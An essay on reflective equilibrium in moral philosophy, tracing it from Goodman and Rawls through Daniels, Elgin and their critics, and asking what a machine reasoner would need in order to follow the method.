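# Reflective equilibrium as a method a machine reasoner could follow

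## What reflective equilibrium is and where it came from

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out which general principles to accept, used mainly in moral and political philosophy. A person who uses it starts from judgments she already holds, for instance that religious persecution is wrong. She looks for principles that would account for those judgments and, wherever a principle and a judgment disagree, changes one or the other, going back and forth until no conflict remains. Philosophers also call the resulting agreement reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman first proposed the procedure in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of logic. John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics to support his theory of justice, as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024).

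The description is structured like an algorithm, with an input, a step to repeat and a stopping condition. It is therefore fair to ask whether a machine could follow it, though Goodman and Rawls both had human reasoners in mind.

### Goodman on rules of inference

Goodman set out the idea in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, published in London in 1954 and in the United States in 1955, according to a University of Edinburgh bibliography of his work. He asked how anyone can justify a rule of inference, whether deductive (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B") or inductive (such as a rule for predicting the next case from past ones). Deriving the rule from something more basic doesn't solve the problem, because the more basic thing also needs to be justified.

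Goodman answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. According to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a rule is acceptable only if it is compatible with the particular inferences people regard as good. A particular inference must be rejected if it conflicts with a rule that people refuse to give up because that rule best accounts for a broad range of their other inferences.

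Rules and inferences can each be revised to fit the other. A gambler watches six reds in a row at roulette and infers that black is due. She also reasons about dice, coins and lotteries on the rule that one spin or throw has no effect on the next, and she is unwilling to give up that rule, so she drops the inference. In other cases the rule needs amending. "Whatever has held in every case so far will hold in the next" sounds like a fair summary of induction, but every day of my life so far has been followed by another, so repeatedly applying the rule implies that I will never die, which nobody accepts.

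Some philosophers think Goodman gives people's actual habits too much weight. Psychologists have found widespread errors in everyday reasoning, and Harvey Siegel asked in 1992 why fit with a practice should justify anything if the practice itself needs correcting. Defenders reply that Goodman meant the corrected practice, which people reach by dropping inferences once they notice a clash with others they will not give up. This reply works for the gambler, but less well for someone whose mistakes all fit together.

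### Rawls and considered judgments

Rawls had worked out a related procedure before Goodman's book, though not yet under this name. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) he asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide which of two competing interests should win. He took inductive logic as his model. Just as logicians look for criteria for determining how far the evidence supports a theory, he wanted principles for determining, given the facts and the interests at stake, which interest deserves preference. Despite the paper's title, he did not expect a mechanical way to find these principles, writing that "there are no mechanical methods of discovery".

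Rawls began by defining a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, follows evidence, reconsiders when she meets new reasons, watches for her own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were her own. He did not define competence by the principles a judge holds, because he wanted to test principles against what competent judges decide, and that definition would have made the test circular.

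He then set seven conditions on their judgments. The judge must be safe from the consequences of her verdict and have nothing personal to gain. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. She must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and she must feel certain. Other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way at other times and places. Finally, she must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, since a verdict reached that way can't test the principle.

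The remaining step was to find an "explication" of these judgments, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdicts, case by case. Fewer principles are better, and Rawls remarked that nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case.

Up to this point, judgments are used only to test principles, but the last of Rawls's four tests lets a principle correct judgments. The first three tests are whether a principle explicates the judgments, wins acceptance after open discussion and settles cases still in dispute. The fourth is whether it can sometimes make competent judges feel that they, not the principle, were mistaken. Rawls's example is that people often blame others for traits those others could not have avoided even if they had chosen to. When shown that this conflicts with a rule against such blame,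 many withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

Rawls named the procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and dropped some parts of the earlier version. Tristram McPherson, a critic of the method, treats the 1951 version as a distinct and inferior precursor in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* (2015). He reads the mature version as concerned with each individual's outlook, whereas the early one relied on the shared verdicts of a group. In the 1971 version, considered judgments are the ones that show a person's moral capacities with the least distortion. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives Rawls's conditions for them as ability, opportunity and desire. The person must be reasonably well informed, must not be frightened or upset, and must not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also allows her to discard judgments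 she makes with hesitation.

Rawls's 1951 rules banned hypothetical cases, but these conditions do not. McPherson notes that the later method does not automatically favor judgments about realistic cases over judgments about outlandish ones. This change allowed much of what moral philosophers now do, including their use of the trolley cases below.

Rawls used the method on his own theory. He argued that fair principles of justice are those that people would choose in an "original position", an imagined situation that limits what they know and what may motivate them. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities only where these make the worst-off as well off as possible. But the principles also had to match considered judgments about justice, and if they did not, the description of the original position could be revised. The judgments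 could be revised too. Even firm convictions, such as those against racial discrimination and religious intolerance, were only "provisional fixed points".

Several philosophers doubt that judgments should be filtered at the start. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, lists some reasons. An outraged person may recognize a gross wrong better than a calm one. Excluding anyone with a stake also biases the method against ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue her own interest. Joseph Raz argued in 1982 that a judgment held with low confidence is likely to be given up later, but that this is no reason to exclude it at the start. David Lewis regarded intuitions and philosophical theories alike as simply opinions, and he did not require them to pass any test before being considered.

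The handout suggests dropping the filter and adding the reasons for it to the reasoner's background theories, meaning her views from outside the topic that bear on it. She could then revise those reasons like anything else. A program following this process could revise a filter stored as one of its beliefs, but not one built into its code.

### Judgments and principles

Rawls wrote in 1974 that people hold considered judgments at every level of generality, so in his usage a judgment can be a general rule as well as a verdict on one case, and generality does not separate judgments from principles. The Harvard handout's examples include "What he did was wrong because it hurt her", "One ought to keep one's promises", and the very abstract claim that two actions alike in all their non-moral properties are also alike morally. Each of these is a judgment if the reasoner holds it.

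What separates the two is mainly the job each does. A judgment is a view the reasoner actually has. A principle is a candidate representation of her outlook, a proposal about what her many views amount to. It has to cover more than one case, while a judgment may cover one or many. (People who build formal models of the method say "commitments" where Rawls says "judgments".)

The same sentence can express a general judgment or a principle. Someone who thinks that people ought to keep their promises has a general judgment. A philosopher who offers that sentence as the best account of her verdicts on broken promises is proposing a principle, and may do so before she has decided whether she believes it. She can then work out its consequences and reject it without ever having believed it.

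### Four sentences about trolleys

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's trolley cases are simple enough to show the method at work. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In a third case, without a trolley, a judge can save five hostages only by framing an innocent person, who will then be executed. The example uses four sentences about these cases.

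1. The judge must not frame the innocent person.
2. The bystander may divert the trolley.
3. No one may push the man off the bridge.
4. One must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

Suppose a reasoner starts with the first three sentences as considered judgments, and someone proposes the fourth as a principle to account for them. Framing the innocent person and pushing the man each kill one to save five, so sentence 4 forbids both, and sentences 1 and 3 follow. But diverting the trolley also kills one to save five, so sentence 4 forbids that too, which contradicts sentence 2.

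Each of these steps needs a fact about the case as well as the principle. If the man on the bridge would survive the fall, for example, sentence 4 would not apply to pushing him. Manuel Cordes makes the general point in a paper that Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarise in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025), their introduction to a journal collection on the method.

The reasoner can resolve the conflict in two ways. One is to keep the principle and give up sentence 2, which she used to find plausible, concluding that the bystander must let the five die. Her judgments on all three cases then follow from one short principle. Thomson did this in "Turning the Trolley" (2008), where she argued, contrary to the view she started from, that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Rechnitzer, in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (2022), reconstructed the argument as an application of the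 method. She found the change of judgment defensible but thought Thomson's position as a whole still fell short of a justified equilibrium.

The other way is to keep sentence 2 and give up sentence 4. That leaves sentences 1 and 3 without a principle behind them, so the reasoner needs a replacement that forbids framing and pushing but allows diverting. One candidate separates killing someone as a means from killing someone as a side effect. The judge's plan works only through the innocent person's punishment, and the man on the bridge has to be there to stop the trolley. The bystander's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. With this principle she keeps all three of her original judgments. She pays for it with a more complicated principle, which the next odd case may upset. (Replacing sentence 4 with its opposite, that one must always save the greatest number, would be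 a poor trade. It would rescue sentence 2 and sacrifice sentences 1 and 3.)

Which way should she go? Rawls said of such conflicts that "we have a choice". He did not give a rule for making it.

### A state, a method and a theory of justification

The Harvard handout distinguishes three meanings of "reflective equilibrium": a state of someone's beliefs, a method for doing philosophy, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. Writers switch between these meanings, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

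As a state, reflective equilibrium depends on how beliefs relate to each other now, whatever their history. A reasoner who accepts sentences 1, 3 and 4 and thinks the bystander must leave the trolley alone has principles and judgments that agree. She may have reached these views by Thomson's route, or she may have grown up with them and never felt drawn to sentence 2. On the usual account, beliefs agree only if they are consistent and some of them support or explain others. Two unrelated opinions are consistent, but neither supports or explains the other.

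The method is a process, and the handout gives a recipe for a simple version of it:

- Start with the initial moral judgments.
- Filter them to get the considered ones.
- Propose principles that explicate these.
- Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
- Repeat the revision until there is an equilibrium.

This is the narrow form, in which the principles are tested only against the reasoner's own judgments. A wide form also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories. Following the procedure does not guarantee reaching an equilibrium. The handout does not assume that anyone ever reaches a final one, or that only one exists.

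The theory of justification is the further claim that beliefs in reflective equilibrium are justified because they are in it. Most philosophers read it as a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs can support one another without a fixed starting point. Its rival, foundationalism, holds that chains of support must end in beliefs that need no support from others. A minority count reflective equilibrium as a modest foundationalism, because principles gain support only through judgments the reasoner actually holds. Beisbart and Brun propose to separate the method from coherentism altogether.

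It is possible to use the method and leave the theory aside. Rawls came close to doing so in a 1974 lecture, "The Independence of Moral Theory". As McPherson reads it, the lecture uses the method to study and compare people's moral conceptions without asking which one is correct. Rawls had also compared the search for a person's moral principles to the search for the grammar behind her sense of which sentences are proper. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the comparison breaks down because people ask whether someone ought to hold her moral principles, especially when they disagree, but nobody asks whether a speaker ought to have her grammar once a linguist has found it.

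A program could in principle check whether a set of sentences is in reflective equilibrium, or carry out some version of the method for reaching it. Neither would establish that the program's conclusions were justified without the further theory that reflective equilibrium justifies conclusions, and an argument for that theory.

### How widely philosophers accept it

By most accounts, reflective equilibrium is the standard method in ethics. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it "the dominant method in moral and political philosophy". *Rawls' Methodological Blueprint* (2015) says that Rawls's primary legacy is having standardised this way of arguing about justice, more than any particular view of justice. Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014) describes the notion as a staple of contemporary analytic philosophy and the method as the default view of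 how philosophers should revise their theories.

The encyclopedia quotes Michael DePaul's 1993 book, which calls reflective equilibrium "the only rational game in town for the moral theorist", and T. M. Scanlon, who called it "the only defensible method" in 2003. Lewis made the broadest claim, that bringing one's opinions into equilibrium was a reasonable goal for philosophers generally. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), cite him and Rosanna Keefe as holding that reflective equilibrium is *the* method of philosophy.

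McPherson agrees that reflective equilibrium is influential, calling it "the most influential methodology in contemporary ethics", but thinks the influence is undeserved. He cites Michael Smith's suggestion that Rawls's account successfully systematises the platitudes philosophers already accept about method, and Shelly Kagan's suggestion that everyone who practises normative theory is at least implicitly committed to something very similar. McPherson's concession is some evidence of the method's influence because he is a critic, though critics also have some interest in picking important targets.

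All of this is philosophers' testimony about their own field. The encyclopedia supports the word "dominant" by citing other philosophers and gives no survey figures. Brun and colleagues observe that philosophers often name reflective equilibrium when a grant application asks for their method, but they call that evidence anecdotal. The claim of dominance is therefore best read as an informed impression, probably right about ethics and much less certain about philosophy as a whole.

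How often philosophers use the method depends on what counts as use. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it, because anyone who argues from examples to principles, or gives up a judgment for the sake of a principle, is probably using it. Rechnitzer, however, finds a striking lack of explicit and traceable applications. Both can be right, because many philosophers argue in this general style but few write down which judgments they started with, which they changed and why. Someone who wanted to program the method would need examples with those steps written down.

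The best-known critic of the method is the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. In a 1974 review of *A Theory of Justice*, he objected that the method is unduly subjectivist and that in practice it favours particular judgments over general principles. He was drawn instead to an approach he found in the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, on which a moral theory that follows from self-evident premises doesn't need to be checked against judgments about cases. On that approach, the clash between sentences 2 and 4 would not count against sentence 4 if sentence 4 followed from self-evident premises. Beisbart and colleagues also cite a 2005 paper by Singer for the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too permissive to be useful.

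Timothy Williamson's doubt, for which they cite his 2007 work, is that the existing accounts may share no tenable core idea that anyone could spell out consistently. This differs from Singer's objection, since Singer can grant that his colleagues follow the method and still tell them to stop. If Williamson is right, it is unclear whether Scanlon, Lewis and the grant applicants are all endorsing the same thing.

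## Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

The trolley reasoner tested a principle against three judgments and, when it failed, looked for a better one. She never asked where her judgments came from, or whether a quite different moral theory was worth considering. Rawls thought a method that stops there has little philosophical interest. In *A Theory of Justice* he contrasted two procedures. In one, a person considers only principles that match the judgments she already holds, apart from minor discrepancies. In the other, she considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. His 1974 lecture called the results narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. He later regretted leaving those names out of the book, according to Norman Daniels's earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

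### Daniels's pair and triple

The usual definitions come from Daniels, in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979, reprinted 1996). He defined the narrow form as an ordered pair of sets, (a) and (b), and the wide form as coherence in an ordered triple that adds (c):

- (a) the considered moral judgments that a given person accepts at a given time;
- (b) a set of moral principles that "economically systematizes" (a);
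- (c) a set of relevant background theories.

"Ordered" means only that each set has its own role. Holmgren (1989) points out in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium* that the background theories can themselves be moral. Theories of what morality is for in a society and of what makes someone the same person over time both belong in (c).

Daniels added (c) because he thought the first two layers could not settle whether a person's views are justified. Suppose her judgments and principles fit together, and someone asks why she should accept them. With nothing else to appeal to, she has to treat either the judgments as intuitions with special authority or the principles as self-evident. Daniels found neither option attractive, since a judgment may reflect only the person's class, her interests or an accident of history.

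The narrow form can still change minds. Daniels's example is the rationing of medical care by age. Many people at first think that age, like race, is morally irrelevant, so that rationing by either is equally wrong. Then they notice that everyone ages but people don't change race, so a rule that treats the old differently from the young, applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave one person worse off than another. Just by comparing cases, some people conclude that age rationing might be acceptable under certain conditions. But one person's narrow equilibrium might be utilitarian, another's Kantian and a third's libertarian, and the narrow form gives no way to choose among them.

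The Harvard handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* gives reasons to doubt that Daniels's triple is what Rawls had in mind. Rawls's 1974 lecture argued that moral theory is largely independent of the theory of meaning and the problem of personal identity, which are the sort of thing Daniels puts in (c). The triple also has no place for rival moral conceptions, which were central for Rawls. So "wide" can mean more rival principles or more kinds of belief. A program that scored a thousand principles against one list of judgments would be wide only in the first sense, while one that checked a single principle against both the judgments and a body of psychology would be wide only in the second. The philosophers Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that the line between the narrow and wide forms is precise, and cases like these make the doubt reasonable. Daniels's version has nevertheless become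 the standard one.

### What the wide form adds

The trolley reasoner ended with a principle that distinguishes killing as a means from killing as a side effect and fits all three of her judgments. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she can stop there. The wide form also requires her to compare the principle with its rivals, including ones that fit her judgments badly. If utilitarianism appeals to her on other grounds, she may adopt it and change the judgments that conflict with it.

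Rawls wrote that people may want to change their considered judgments once they see the principles behind them, "even though these principles are a perfect fit". For example, someone might learn that the principle that best accounts for her judgments about whom to help is "help people who resemble you". The principle and the judgments don't conflict, but she may well want to revise the judgments. A program that revises judgments only when it detects a conflict would leave them unchanged.

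The wide form also brings in arguments for and against each principle. Many of these are thought experiments, such as the utility monster, a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that utilitarianism seems to favour giving it everything. A utilitarian may respond by modifying the theory, which adds a new candidate principle. The new theory then faces its own objections, so the list of candidates grows as the reasoner works through it.

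In Rawls's original position, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own wealth or talents. A reasoner may be more confident that a fair choice requires this ignorance than she is of any particular principle of justice. If so, she has a new argument for whatever principles people would choose there.

Background theories also affect the choice of principles. Rawls required that people raised under his principles be able to keep to them without too much strain, and whether they can is partly a question of psychology. A principle could match every judgment a reasoner has, and the reasoner could still choose a rival because few people could live by the first.

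### The independence constraint

Adding background theories creates a risk of circularity. If a reasoner accepts a background theory only because it leads to the principles she already favours, that theory can't give those principles further support.

Daniels tried to rule this out with what he called the independence constraint. Some of the considered judgments constrain the principles, and some constrain the background theories. He required that "some interesting, nontrivial portions" of these two sets have no members in common. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states a stricter version, in which no judgment may do both jobs, and illustrates it with a case about poverty. The case involves four claims:

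1. No one should be very badly off. (This is a considered judgment.)
2. A just society ensures that no one is very badly off. (This is the principle, known as sufficientarianism.)
3. No one should be badly off except through her own genuine choice. (This background theory is luck egalitarianism.)
4. No one is responsible for her choices. (This background theory is hard determinism.)

Claim 1 supports claim 2 directly. Claims 3 and 4 seem to support it as well, because if no one is responsible for her choices, then no one is ever badly off through a genuine choice, so no one should be badly off at all. But if the reasoner's only ground for claim 4 is claim 1, the two theories add no independent support. Dropping claim 1 would remove the ground for claim 4, and claim 3 alone allows a person who gambled away her savings to be very badly off, so nothing would be left to support claim 2. If the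 reasoner had instead accepted hard determinism because of what she had learned about the causes of human behaviour, she could drop claim 1 and the argument from claims 3 and 4 would still stand.

Michael DePaul argues that the constraint is superfluous because anyone who deliberately made up her background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method anyway. The reply is that the circularity need not be deliberate. The reasoner in the example may sincerely believe in hard determinism and never have noticed that it appealed to her because it vindicated her sympathy for the poor.

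Daniels also wanted to guard against principles that fit a person's judgments by accident. Every coin in someone's pocket may happen to be silver, but nobody takes that for a law of nature, because no theory connects being in the pocket with being silver. A moral principle might likewise fit by luck, and independent background theories offer a way to find out. DePaul's alternative is to test the principle on many more cases. This should catch lucky fits, but it is less likely to catch a bias that runs through all the reasoner's judgments, because each new case will bring out the same bias. According to the Stanford entry, Holmgren thinks a combination of the two may be best.

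D. W. Haslett also objected in 1987 that the constraint encourages people to hold back some judgments when choosing principles so that they can use them later for the background theories. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), Knight replies that Haslett misreads the constraint. A judgment that bears on the principles counts as support for them whether or not the reasoner mentions it, so she can't keep it in reserve.

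The Harvard handout has a more basic difficulty with the word "constrains". In equilibrium the principles should account for all the considered judgments, so in one sense all of them constrain the principles. In another, historical sense, a judgment constrains a theory if the reasoner once revised the theory because the two conflicted. Checking this requires a record of past revisions, which few people keep but a program easily could.

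### Whether initial judgments keep any priority

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner's initial judgments, though open to revision, should have some advantage over those she forms later.

Catherine Elgin, who built a general theory of knowledge around reflective equilibrium, thinks that initially tenable commitments "have a presumption in their favor" and that a reasoner needs a reason to give one up. Otherwise the reasoner could make its views cohere simply by ignoring whatever counted against them.

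Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (2021), think this presumption conflates two ideas. The first is that a reasoner must be able to explain her changes in a way that makes it plausible that she is still talking about the same subject. If someone revised her moral views until they permitted hurting people for fun, we would conclude that she had stopped doing moral theory. The second is that coherence can strengthen credibility but can't create it, so some of the final judgments must be credible for reasons other than coherence. A reasoner need not have held these judgments at the start. If she hears convincing testimony halfway through, the judgment she forms then has credibility of its own. Baumberger and Brun exclude judgments that she adopts only because her current theory implies them, since these can't count as a check on the theory.

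DePaul takes the opposite side from Elgin. He distinguishes conservative and radical versions of the method. In the conservative version, a reasoner revises her judgments only to remove incoherence among them, and she decides which to give up by how committed she was to each at the start. In the radical version, she revises wherever reflection leads her, whatever her initial commitments. She might be persuaded by Marx or Nietzsche, undergo something like a conversion, and end with views that have little connection to her old ones. DePaul objects that the conservative version assumes people start with as much of the truth about morality as they will ever have.

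In a 1987 paper that Knight quotes, DePaul remarked that once the initial judgments are settled, "perhaps a machine" could do all the work of justification in the conservative version. He meant this as a criticism. The remark is encouraging for someone who wants to build such a machine, but it applies only to the version that DePaul thinks people should reject.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Elgin grants that a consideration with no initial standing can sometimes displace one that has it. Rawls said that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". The Stanford entry concludes that the remaining dispute is whether initial judgments get a weak presumption in their favor. The presumption would matter most when a judgment and a principle seem equally plausible. Elgin would then have the reasoner keep the judgment, while DePaul would not treat her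 having held it first as a reason to prefer it.

### Coherentist and foundationalist readings

This dispute bears on whether reflective equilibrium is a coherentist or foundationalist theory of justification. The wide form supports the more common coherentist reading, since it lets a reasoner revise any belief in light of any other and lets a principle gain support by fitting into a large system. Some coherentists add that the reasoner needs beliefs about how reliable her moral beliefs are, as well as the moral beliefs themselves.

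Knight argues for a partly foundationalist reading with an example of two packages of judgments, principles and background theories. Each package is coherent, but they contradict each other, and nothing outside them favours either. A reasoner who has considered everything accepts the first package. Coherence can't explain why the first is justified for her, since the second is just as coherent. According to Knight, the first is justified for her because she believes it. He concludes that actual belief contributes to justification independently of coherence, although he thinks coherence contributes too and calls his view a mixture.

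The argument shows only that coherence can't select between the packages, and someone could conclude from this that neither is more justified than the other. It also depends on there being a fact about which package the reasoner believes. If a program holds both packages in memory, its designers would have to say what makes one of them the program's own view.

DePaul argued in 1986 that the method, narrow or wide, is compatible with both theories of justification (*Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?*, 2007, the second handout from the Harvard course).

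### Singer's argument from evolution

Peter Singer's 2005 argument about the footbridge is a useful test of the distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. Most people think that the bystander may divert the trolley but that no one may push the man off the bridge. Joshua Greene and colleagues reported in 2001 that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" cases like the push than when they considered otherwise similar impersonal ones. Singer's explanation is that for most of human history people could kill only at close quarters, so they evolved a strong emotional response to that kind of violence. Killing someone by switching a trolley has been possible for only a century or two, which is too short a time for such a response to evolve. Singer argues that it has no moral significance that one way of killing is older than the other.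 He concludes that considered judgments should not have the central role that reflective equilibrium gives them.

A narrow reasoner can't use this argument, because she considers only her moral judgments and the principles that account for them. The argument is about what caused one of those judgments, that pushing is wrong. The usual filter for considered judgments doesn't exclude that judgment either, because someone can be calm, well informed and have nothing to gain, and still make it because of an evolved response. If the narrow reasoner's principle about means and side effects accounts for the judgment, she keeps it.

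A reasoner using wide reflective equilibrium can include Singer's claims among her background theories. According to the Stanford entry, Folke Tersman described two ways of using them in a 2008 reply to Singer. The reasoner could change her standard for considered judgments to exclude those distorted by evolved emotion, or she could admit the footbridge judgment and then revise it in light of Singer's theory. Either way, she can accept everything Singer says about the footbridge without abandoning the method.

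I think Tersman's reply succeeds against Singer's conclusion about the method, but it leaves open what the reasoner should believe about the footbridge. She might doubt the evolutionary story, or accept it and still think that using someone as a means is wrong. Suppose Singer persuades her to drop the footbridge judgment and always save the greatest number. She would then also have to let the judge frame an innocent person. Framing involves no violence at close quarters, so Singer's explanation doesn't obviously cover her judgment against it. She would need a further argument before giving up that judgment.

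The independence constraint also applies here. If a utilitarian distrusts emotional responses mainly because they conflict with utilitarianism, that distrust can't count as further evidence for utilitarianism. Singer's premises are less vulnerable to this problem because they rest on brain imaging, a claim about human prehistory, and the moral premise that it doesn't matter how long a method of killing has existed.

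Singer was unimpressed by replies of this sort and called the wide form "close to vacuous" for absorbing its critics' arguments.

### What a machine would need

To follow the narrow, conservative version, a machine would need a list of judgments with a degree of commitment to each, some candidate principles, and a rule for resolving conflicts. For the wide version, someone, or the machine itself, would also have to supply rival principles and the arguments about them, and the machine would have to recognise when an argument called for a principle that nobody had listed. It would also need background theories and a record of what supports each one, so that it could test for the kind of circularity in the poverty example. This test may be harder than it sounds, because if a system learned its moral judgments and its background theories from the same texts, the two might share a source even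 when they have no sentence in common.

In the radical version, DePaul wants the inquirer to consider how her life and her experience of literature, film and theatre have shaped her capacity for moral judgment, and to make sure this capacity is neither naive nor corrupted. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women to offset the limits of his own upbringing. If designers typed in a program's judgments as a list, the program has no capacity for moral judgment apart from that list, so the designers could only correct the list.

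Nobody, human or machine, is likely to complete the wide form. Rawls wrote that "it is doubtful whether one can ever reach this state" of having considered all the principles and arguments. In practice he compared his theory with a few familiar alternatives and claimed only that this brought him closer to the ideal. A faster machine could compare more alternatives, but its speed wouldn't help it determine when the list was complete. The same problem arises with background theories. As the first Harvard handout points out, a theory that bears on ethics has other theories that bear on it, and those have others in turn, until most of philosophy is included. A designer would have to decide where to stop, and that decision would be part of the machine's method. The reasons for it would be open to the same scrutiny as any other background belief.

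## Whether the method is specific enough to follow

After a designer decides how many rival principles and background theories her program should consider, she still needs instructions for what it should do with them. Several philosophers think reflective equilibrium provides no such instructions, and some think it isn't a method at all.

### The emptiness objection

Joseph Raz made this objection in 1982, and Singer (2005) and McPherson (2015) made it again in their own ways. It goes roughly like this:

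1. A method must rule something out. If every way of inquiring counts as following it, advice to follow it is useless.
2. In the wide form, a reasoner considers every relevant argument, including arguments about how to reason. Whatever way of reasoning she ends up with, she can say that the arguments led her there.
3. So the wide form rules nothing out, and it is not a method.

Tersman's answer to Singer about the footbridge shows why critics believe the middle step. If defenders can always reply that a reasoner could accept the criticism and keep the method, it is hard to see what would count as disagreeing with them. Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that the method only takes philosophers back to "the usual philosophical argument" about which methods and theories are good.

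McPherson takes a method to be a set of instructions for reaching some philosophical goal, and one reason to want such instructions is to settle disputes about how to argue. For example, philosophers disagree about whether verdicts on outlandish cases should count for as much as plausible general principles. Giving priority to the principles makes it much easier to defend consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. McPherson finds that reflective equilibrium does not settle such disputes in any informative way, and that someone following it can take either side.

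Beisbart and Brun report that Singer also thinks the method would be distinctive only if moral judgments had some immunity from revision. Combined with his evolutionary argument, this creates a dilemma. If the judgments have some immunity, the method protects what may be relics of prehistory, and if they have none, it amounts to weighing everything and believing what seems best. Rawls's later writings made it easy to read the method the second way, since he described the goal as a view that would survive rational consideration of all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments for them.

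### Scanlon's reply

T. M. Scanlon conceded in 2003 that the charge of emptiness is "largely correct", because a reasoner can bring rival methods of justification into the process. But he argued that the method still has limits. It does not allow a reasoner to pick out some class of judgments or principles in advance as justified on another basis, or to leave any class of considered judgments out of the process.

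Some philosophers hold views that he excludes. Singer, for example, prefers self-evident premises. The Stanford entry adds Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare, who each proposed a way to justify moral views before, or without, any search for equilibrium. So the middle step of the objection is false as it stands, and the argument fails to show that the method has no content.

A designer could use Scanlon's two exclusions to reject some programs, but not to choose among the rest. The exclusions prohibit a program from marking any belief as unrevisable and from blocking any class of considered judgments at the input. A program that flipped a coin whenever a principle and a judgment conflicted would obey both prohibitions, and so would one that always dropped whichever belief it held less firmly.

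Defenders can answer that a theory of justification doesn't have to give instructions specific enough to follow. Beisbart and Brun compare reflective equilibrium with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists aren't expected to list the reliable processes, since finding them is a job for other fields. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the problem for someone designing a machine reasoner, who couldn't write a program from the definition of reliabilism either.

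### What a program would still need

A program needs at least six things that the usual description leaves open.

The method needs a list of judgments to start from. Goodman began with the inferences people accept. Rawls and Daniels admit only considered judgments, and Elgin starts from commitments that are "initially tenable". These criteria apply only to judgments someone has already produced. Nobody can write down every moral view they hold, so they have to begin with a selection, and Beisbart and Brun think there is probably no way to determine that selection uniquely.

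The program also needs a format for storing the judgments. Goodman, Rawls, Daniels and Elgin were writing for people, who can leave their opinions in ordinary language, but a program's format affects which conflicts it can detect. It can detect the contradiction between "the bystander may divert the trolley" and "one must let five die if saving them requires killing one" only if it has some rule connecting "may" with "must". Elgin's view makes the format harder to choose, because it also treats the standards for evaluating a position as commitments that a reasoner may revise. A program following her version would need to be able to rewrite its own scoring rule.

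The method also needs a supply of candidate principles. Goodman's reasoner amends rules she already has. Rawls's ideal reasoner considers every plausible candidate, but he allowed that in practice she may consider only the theories she knows of or that occur to her. Elgin asks only that the final position be "as good as any available alternative". A person can draw alternatives from her education and imagination, but a program depends on a list someone wrote or on a procedure for generating principles, which none of the four provides.

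Next, the program must work out what a principle implies. Goodman speaks of the inferences a rule yields and Daniels of principles that systematize judgments. Both depend on facts, as the trolley cases showed. Brun and colleagues report Cordes's example of the double jeopardy principle in British law, which barred courts from re-examining a case they had already decided. Once DNA testing existed, the principle came to clash with people's convictions, and Britain gave it up. People's moral outlook did not have to change first, only their belief about what re-examining a case could establish. A program would therefore need factual beliefs and a way to apply phrases such as "as a means" to a described case. Daniels also wants some beliefs to support others without implying them, so a logic engine alone would not be enough.

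Philosophers have written most about which side should yield in a conflict, and here Goodman comes closest to a rule. A reasoner amends a rule if it yields an inference she is unwilling to accept, and rejects an inference if it violates a rule she is unwilling to amend. There are four possible combinations:

| | Unwilling to amend the rule | Willing to amend the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Unwilling to drop the inference** | Both instructions apply, and she can't follow both | Amend the rule |
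| **Willing to drop the inference** | Drop the inference | Neither instruction applies |

Goodman's instructions settle a conflict between a rule and a judgment when the reasoner is willing to give up only one of them. They don't settle it when she cares strongly about both or would give up either. Rawls leaves her to choose, and in McPherson's summary of Rawls she modifies, adds or abandons principles and judgments "as one deems appropriate on reflection". Daniels's Stanford entry has her revise "at all levels" when beliefs challenge one another. Elgin's weak presumption in favour of initial judgments could break a tie, if someone first defined what counts as one. Encyclopedia.com's article on the method has her decide by what seems most likely to be true after thorough reflection. That gives her a goal, though some defenders of the method do not accept truth as the goal.

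Finally, the program needs a stopping condition. Goodman's reasoner stops when rules and inferences agree. Rawls's stops when the principles match her judgments "duly pruned and adjusted", and Daniels requires background theories to cohere with both. Elgin requires the parts of the position to be reasonable in light of one another, and the whole to be reasonable in light of the initial commitments. But agreement comes in degrees, and none of the four says how much is enough.

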